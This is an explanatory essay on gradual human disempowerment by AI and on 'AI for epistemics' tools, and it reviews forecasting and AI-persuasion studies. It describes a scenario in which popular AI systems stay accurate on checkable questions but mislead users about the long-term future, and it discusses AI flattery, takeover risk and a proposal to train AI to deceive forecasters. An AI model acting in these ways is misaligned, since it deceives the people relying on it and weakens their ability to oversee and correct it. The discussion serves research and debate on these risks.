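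Several readers of *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., January 2025) objected online that people who can't check an AI's work may not need to if the AI is honest as well as capable. It would tell them when something was going wrong, including when they were losing control, and they would become disempowered only if they ignored it. One critic thought ordinary self-interest would be enough, because shareholders and board members want to keep their power and would ask an AI how to do so. The advice would be useful unless the AI deliberately misled them or made no effort.

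Tom Davidson develops the objection at greater length in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, notes he describes as very rough. He points out that a few dozen people control the leading AI companies and the most powerful governments. If researchers had solved alignment, truthful AI advisers far more intelligent than any human could warn these people that they were heading for catastrophe. The group would be small enough to strike a deal, and AI could help them negotiate. Davidson accepts that most people might lose their influence to this elite. He guesses that extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI is about ten times more likely than the elite also losing power despite solved alignment.

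He also questions whether handing decisions to AI would be a loss. He describes people as selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and compares leaving important decisions to them with leaving them to a ten-year-old. An aligned AI might govern better and give people more effective control over what happens to them. He thinks refusing to hand decisions over could be "a grave mistake".

Davidson also argues that most of the work on gradual disempowerment can wait until it is under way. It would unfold slowly enough for people to study it as it happened, with much better AI to help them, whereas it may be too late to resist an AI takeover or AI-assisted coup by the time it is visible.

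### Whom would the advisers serve?

In reply to Davidson's notes, Jan Kulveit argues that the outcome depends on whom the AI is aligned to. If the American government's AI systems serve the government as an institution, the officials nominally in charge may come to approve whatever the systems recommend. If the systems serve the president personally, the republic has become a dictatorship, and Kulveit expects both officials and citizens to fight that. He thinks the first arrangement is more likely, because people at the top of large organisations already tend to serve the organisation more than they direct it.

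His example is the British tax authority, which still collects money in the king's name. Medieval kings had a large say in those taxes and could spend the proceeds, but today's king has neither power. Another commenter objected that the history looks more like a violent takeover followed by surrenders than a loss of power that kings didn't notice. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I and drove out James II, and later monarchs gave way partly because they knew what had happened to those two. The objection is fair, though the monarchy still shows that someone can keep a title after losing the power that went with it.

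Davidson asked in return why the officials would not foresee this and change the AI's goals. He also asked why an AI that really served the state wouldn't pursue the state's formal purposes, such as protecting its people. Kulveit's reply does not fully answer this. Institutions often neglect their stated purposes, but an honest AI could tell an official when this happens.

People who defer to AI may not feel any need to question it. David Duvenaud, a co-author of "Gradual Disempowerment", told the interviewer Rob Wiblin in August 2025 that he expects politicians gradually to become "passthroughs" for AI. He thinks that at first, politicians who used AI would do their jobs better and voters would feel better represented, so anyone watching for problems would see several years of improvement.

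### Does competition punish people who listen?

The other main reply is that leaders could hear the warning, believe it and still be unable to act on it. One defender of the paper imagined two rival teams of people and AI. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Team B gives the same instruction but adds that its people must stay in charge. If only the more powerful team survives, the defender expects it to be team A, whose people no longer control it. Stopping to take advice would put a team at a disadvantage if a rival's AI could decide in seconds what a committee decides in a week.

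The critic who had relied on self-interest answered that an aligned AI could compete just as hard for team B and still let its people decide how to use the winnings. Keeping people in charge would then cost almost nothing. If alignment were unsolved, team B would have to spend time on it, and the critic put rough numbers on the cost. Suppose that team B starts anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead, with every position equally likely, and pauses for one month to work on safety. It now wins only if it began more than a month ahead, which has a probability of two in six. If the safety work succeeds half the time, the chance that team B wins with its people in control is

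2/6 × 1/2 = 1/6

compared with 1/2 if there had been no need to pause. That is a heavy price, but the critic sees it as one that team B pays once. After that, its AI would help to keep its successors aligned.

The defender expects careful users to lose ground with each new AI. Even if the AI is aligned, they cannot know that until they have checked, and thorough checking takes substantial resources. A rival who skips the checks gets ahead if the AI happens to be aligned. Skill at oversight reduces this disadvantage, because people who are good at evaluating AI can check it with fewer resources.

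Duvenaud has the same worry about governments. He told Wiblin that parties would promise to keep humans in charge and then find that competition prevented it. But one of the paper's authors conceded in the earlier discussion that even the direction of the effect is uncertain. Better advisers might help rival countries reach agreements or help each country devise cleverer threats.

### Telling a good adviser from a bad one

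In Davidson's view, people don't need to be experts to oversee AI. A minister need not follow the economics herself, but she has to choose an honest AI adviser over one that flatters her, and choose well again each time developers replace it with a newer system. Davidson assumes that leaders will want truthful AI and be able to get it.

He then tries to argue the opposite case by describing how that presumption could fail. In his scenario, many people come to prefer AI that plays down the danger. Developers stop offering truthful AI on some subjects because its answers make them look bad. A minority still uses honest systems, but everyone else treats the minority's warnings as attacks on their status. The popular systems remain accurate on anything users can verify and mislead them only about the long-term future. Davidson found this story more convincing than he had expected, though still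 unlikely. Honesty about checkable questions might well carry over to questions users can't check, and companies' employees would have strong reasons to want the truth.

His argument is weakest on questions whose answers people cannot check. People who cannot assess an adviser's reasoning usually judge the adviser by results. For example, a patient who knows no medicine can tell whether she got better. But an AI's record of being right about ten thousand tax returns does not show that it is right about the effects of automating the tax office over the next forty years. Those effects will be known only after the people who used to do the work have retired.

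An AI adviser can also obey people without making them wiser. If a man would rather not examine a belief he cherishes, an AI that leaves it alone is doing what he wants, even if the belief eventually ruins him. Developers could build an AI that pressed him to reconsider, but then they would be deciding which of his wishes the AI should act on.

The argument for gradual disempowerment also depends on assumptions, unless it rests on competition alone. If the problem is that people trust bad advisers, they must keep trusting them for decades, even as rival AI systems point out one another's mistakes and countries that chose better advisers visibly prosper. That is possible, but it requires much more than the automation bias found in experiments.

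Davidson's plan to fix problems as they emerge is reasonable for harms that people can see and undo, but much riskier for decisions they cannot reverse. Noticing bad results is enough only while a government can still reverse a handover. After that, the government depends on having chosen the right adviser beforehand.

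## Can AI be used to strengthen human reasoning instead?

A government could choose its AI advisers more safely if it had good ways to test them. Some researchers want to use AI to build such tests, along with other tools that help people and institutions reach true and well-considered beliefs. They call this programme AI for epistemics. Lukas Finnveden set out much of it in two essays, *Project ideas* (2024) and *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), both on the website of the research organisation Forethought. The Future of Life Foundation does similar work under the name AI for human reasoning. Oly Sourbut, a researcher there, discusses fact-checking, scenario planning and standards for honest AI in the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *How AI Can Help Humanity Reason Better (with Oly Sourbut)*. The episode also has a chapter on whether people's own abilities might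 atrophy.

Finnveden thinks an AI catastrophe would most likely be a mistake. Hardly anyone with power wants AI to take over, so if it does, the likely reason is that people underestimated the danger. He writes that if he expected people to have well-calibrated beliefs about that danger, he would more than halve his estimate of its probability. This is his personal guess, but it explains why he emphasizes reasoning so much.

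Finnveden also thinks good AI could make people's reasoning worse. Until now, people and groups have needed fairly accurate beliefs to gain and keep influence. He argues that if AI makes all the decisions that affect a person's power, her beliefs can deteriorate without her losing any power. This resembles the argument about implicit alignment, applied to sound reasoning, which institutions would no longer need from people.

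### Which tools would last, and who should get them?

Finnveden warns that a lot of work on AI tools for human reasoning will soon be worthless. AI researchers have often found that methods that use more computing power overtake methods built on human expertise, a pattern they call the bitter lesson. Companies will also build anything with an obvious market. He therefore prefers projects that would become more useful with more computing power, such as software that writes thousands of forecasting questions and later looks up the answers.

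He also wants experiments on which kinds of argument lead people towards the truth and which mislead them. These are more urgent because they need human subjects. Researchers can train an AI on only old documents and ask it to forecast events that have already happened, but they can't do this with people who remember how things turned out.

Finnveden wants AI companies and governments to have the tools early, since they will make the most consequential decisions. He wants opposition parties and other institutions to get them at about the same time so that they can all check one another. He would also like everyone to agree on methods soon. A politician may accept an AI forecasting method while she still expects its forecasts to support her position, but once they contradict it, she has a reason to call the method unreliable.

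### Five proposed tools

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) describes five tools for the public and the experts it relies on. One of them extends an existing feature of the social network X that shows a correction with a post if readers across the political spectrum find the correction helpful.

| Tool | What it would do | What the user must still judge |
|---|---|---|
| Community notes for everything | Add short corrections to misleading material anywhere online | Whether the correction is right |
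| Rhetoric highlighting | Mark loaded language, unsupported claims and misused sources as someone reads or writes | Whether the argument holds up without them |
| Reliability tracking | Rate public figures on their facts, predictions and promises | Whether a good record carries over to a new claim |
| Epistemic virtue evals | Test AI systems for flattery, bias and overconfidence, and publish rankings | Whether the tests measure what matters |
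| Provenance tracing | Show the chain of sources behind a claim, back to the original data | Whether the original evidence is any good |

Most of this is technically possible now, though some of it is expensive. Forethought estimates that a note on one post would cost between one and ten cents, which is trivial if thousands of people read it. Highlighting rhetoric for a single reader would cost at least $1 an hour at 2025 prices, and possibly hundreds. This assumes the person reads 30 pages an hour, with 20 sentences a page and five AI checks per sentence, which would use about 3 million tokens, the small units of text that AI companies charge for.

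Forethought expects most of the benefit to come from changed incentives. If lying reliably makes politicians look bad, they will lie less, so even people who never use the tools will hear fewer lies. The plan could therefore succeed without improving anyone's reasoning.

### How to score a pundit

Reliability tracking is the easiest of the five to work through with numbers. Suppose a pundit makes ten predictions, says each time that she is 90% sure, and six come true. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score. For each prediction, take the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), square it, and average the results. Lower is better. Her score is

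(6 × 0.1² + 4 × 0.9²) / 10 = 0.33

A colleague who said 60% each time about the same events gets

(6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6²) / 10 = 0.24

Someone who knew nothing and always said 50% would score 0.25. The confident pundit scored worse than that, and her colleague scored barely better. He correctly estimated how often he would be right, but he couldn't tell which events would happen. A forecaster who gave 80% to the six events that happened and 20% to the other four would score 0.04.

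Ten predictions are enough to cast doubt on the first pundit. If the events she predicted were independent and each had a 90% chance of happening, six or fewer would happen in only about one in 80 such sets. If she had said 70% and those odds were right, six or fewer would happen 35% of the time, so the same result wouldn't justify calling her overconfident. Forethought suggests checking hundreds or tens of thousands of claims for each person, at a cost of a few cents to hundreds of dollars.

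Pundits can also game the score by predicting only what everyone already expects or by deleting their failed predictions. To counter this, Forethought would track who makes interesting claims and who deletes old ones. Vague claims are a worse problem. If a pundit says that inflation "will be a serious problem", the AI has to decide what she meant before it can score her, and Forethought suggests averaging over the plausible readings. A voter who sees only the final rating defers to all those decisions, so Forethought wants users to be able to inspect the method.

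### Better answers, easier checking or better reasoning

The same database of predictions could help that voter in three ways. A rating gives her a better answer about whom to trust. A list of the failed predictions, with links, helps her check the rating. An exercise in forecasting before she sees the results trains her to judge without the tool. Supporters of AI for epistemics want all three, but they can easily confuse them, and success at one may weaken another.

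Suppose the voter answers 70% of factual questions correctly on her own, and an AI answers 90% correctly. If she adopts all its answers, her accuracy rises by 20 percentage points, but she exercises less independent judgment and accepts every one of the AI's mistakes, including those she would have caught.

Finnveden writes that AI should lead people to the truth as well as being right itself, and some of his proposals would make people do some of the reasoning. He suggests that AI could write exercises for mental habits that someone wants to practise, search her stated views for contradictions, or tell her how people with other ideologies would answer an argument. He adds that researchers should test whether any of this helps.

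In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) report a mathematics trial with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. They randomly assigned classes to practise with an ordinary chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4, a tutoring version of it, or only their books and notes. The tutoring version had the solutions, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints without giving away the answer.

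During practice, pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than those without AI, and pupils with the tutor scored 127% higher. Then everyone took an exam unaided. Those who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI, and didn't realise they had learned less. Those who had practised with the tutor did about as well as the pupils without AI.

Good design therefore prevented the harm, which is encouraging for people building teaching tools. But the tutor more than doubled practice scores without improving scores on unaided work, so anyone judging it by practice scores would have greatly overrated it. The trial lasted only a few sessions and used a 2023 model, so a better tutor used for a year might do more.

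### How good are AI forecasters?

AI's ability to supply better answers is no longer much in doubt, at least for questions that resolve within months. The forecasting site Metaculus runs a tournament in which professional forecasters and AI systems answer the same questions. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, far too little to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). The gap was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

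Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, so a user who couldn't tell the good bots from the rest would have got much worse advice.

The Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, ForecastBench, supports the same conclusion. It compares AI with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower is better), and projected that AI would catch up in late 2026. By July 2026, several systems had scores statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters', according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

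The superforecasting firm Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts all came from 2024, so the institute was comparing new AI with old human forecasts. The institute acknowledges this and had planned to collect new human forecasts in the autumn. The Metaculus result doesn't have that weakness, and it makes rough parity believable.

Neither contest tests whether people who read AI forecasts reason any better. Nor do they directly test forecasts about the distant future, which matter most for irreversible decisions. Finnveden proposes that researchers study forecasts of up to a year to find out which kinds of reasoning succeed, then apply the lessons to longer-range forecasts. He wants the lessons in a form people can understand, such as whether arguments from analogy tend to work. He also wants a team to train AI to mislead forecasters, to see whether they notice. This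 is a sensible way to learn something about an adviser's reasoning before its long-range predictions can be checked, although it assumes that the reasoning that works over twelve months also works over forty years.

### Does persuasive AI favour the truth?

Finnveden would like AI to be better at persuading people of true things than of false ones. If it were, more persuasive AI would tend to leave people better informed. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) had 19 models argue for assigned positions on 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. It then used AI, validated against professional fact-checkers, to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims.

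The most effective instruction was to use facts and evidence. It moved people's views by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. But the most persuasive models became less accurate when told to use facts and evidence. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, raters judged 62% of claims accurate under that instruction and 78% under the others. When the researchers used a second model to pick the replies most likely to change someone's mind, open models became 2.3 points more persuasive and the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 percentage points.

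The models' false claims do not seem to have made them persuasive. Telling one model to make things up led it to make more inaccurate claims but did not make it more persuasive. Among conversations with equal numbers of claims, those with more false ones weren't more persuasive either. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that training models to imitate successful earlier conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 points and left persuasiveness about the same. Developers can therefore make AI both accurate and persuasive.

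This is mixed evidence for Finnveden's hope. Lying gave the models no advantage, but getting things wrong doesn't seem to have been much of a disadvantage either. The experiment also tests the hope only indirectly, because the participants judged policies, which are not simply true or false.

Newer models are even more persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) set AI against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues and had paid time to research them. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them did not close the gap, but limiting the AI to replies of human length and speed did. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without these limits and about 12 with them.

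Across the conditions tested, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. On average, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate. The persuasive effect fell from 12.9 points straight after the conversation to 1.9 points when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again 5 to 10 months later.

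The best argument for tools that trace and verify sources is that nobody can check 37 claims in 15 minutes. The tools could do the tedious part of checking while the reader decides what the evidence shows. But if she reads only their verdict, she is relying on a second AI instead of the first.

### Who would use the tools?

People may not want AI tools that strengthen their reasoning. A chatbot that corrects its users must compete with one that agrees with them, and users already tend to approve of potentially disempowering conversations. Forethought accepts that most people won't seek the tools out. It proposes building them into browsers and social networks, or offering them to experts, much as weather satellites improve forecasts for people who never look at satellite data. It also hopes that published tests for flattery would embarrass developers into reducing it.

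Large platforms will sometimes adopt such a tool, as X did with community notes. But a platform that makes money from attention has reasons to prefer a weak version. A commenter on a Forethought essay saw motivation as most of the problem, because people fall back on beliefs that bind them to their group when they feel threatened or find the truth too hard to establish. Finnveden similarly worries that people might ask their AI assistants to shield them from views they find reprehensible, some of which could be correct.

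People could also come to depend on these tools. In 2026, Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* listed this among the risks, but none of the measures it recommends is aimed directly at it. The earlier proposals that come closest to addressing it are Finnveden's practice exercises and Forethought's idea of using rhetoric highlighting in classrooms to show why a passage misleads. A classroom version could hide its marks until pupils had made their own, which would be similar to the hints that protected the Turkish pupils. An always-on version that spotted misleading rhetoric for them would be closer to the ordinary chatbot.

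### What becomes hard when AI builds the tools

That 2026 article is mostly about a later stage, when AI does much of the research and programming. Anyone with enough computing power could then build strong tools quickly. Forethought expects the remaining difficulties to be getting people to trust the right tools and knowing whether a tool is accurate when nobody can check its answers.

Forecasting is the easy case because events eventually show which forecasts were right. Philosophy is much harder because a bad conceptual argument can feel as satisfying as one that makes things clearer. A developer who trains an AI on people's approval may therefore get one that is merely persuasive. Forethought calls this epistemic misalignment and admits that it has no clear picture of a solution. If people use one AI to judge another's philosophy, they also have to make sure that the judge's errors shrink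 rather than compound.

Early popularity could make a bad AI tool hard to replace. People trust what others use, and a tool can recommend itself and disparage its rivals. Forethought still favours releasing good tools early, reasoning that some product will get the first-mover advantage anyway.

Whoever controls a widely trusted tool would also gain power. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that equal access to persuasive AI would not prevent this, since the companies that build it could decide which positions it argues for. Forethought proposes that the tools be open to inspection and built by organisations whose incentives match the public's. It concedes that such organisations may lack the money to build them, and suggests that they instead test tools built by richer organisations.

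Finnveden wants institutions with different political loyalties to verify AI systems or train their own, so that people can see whether the systems reach the same answers. Agreement between the systems would mean much less if they shared the same blind spots. He would also ban payments to developers for making an AI favour the payer.

### The remedies that Kulveit and colleagues propose

The 2025 paper on gradual disempowerment lists ways to strengthen human influence, three of which overlap with AI for epistemics. Kulveit and colleagues would require AI systems or their outputs to be understandable enough for people to navigate law, institutions and science on their own. They want AI delegates that represent a person's interests faithfully and can keep up with other AI systems. They also want better forecasting tools and tools for cooperation and bargaining.

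Understandable outputs help independent judgment most, because they let people check an answer. But if outputs must be understandable and the best tax rule is too complicated for citizens to follow, the government has to settle for a simpler and less effective one. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more value a limit on AI sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it, and a requirement that outputs be understandable would create the same incentive.

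An AI delegate can preserve a person's influence even though she defers to it, but it doesn't strengthen her reasoning. A tenant whose AI negotiates with her landlord's AI may get a fair rent she could never have won herself, and get it faster than any human could negotiate it. But she still needs a way to tell whether the delegate served her well, and she gets no practice at negotiating.

Forecasting tools could warn people before they hand something over to AI. Kulveit and colleagues mention conditional prediction markets, where traders bet on what would happen if, say, a government automated its tax office, and get their money back if it doesn't. Traders make money only by knowing something the market price doesn't yet reflect, so these markets pay some people to keep thinking for themselves. But AI forecasters are now about as good as professionals, so many of those traders may soon be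 AIs.
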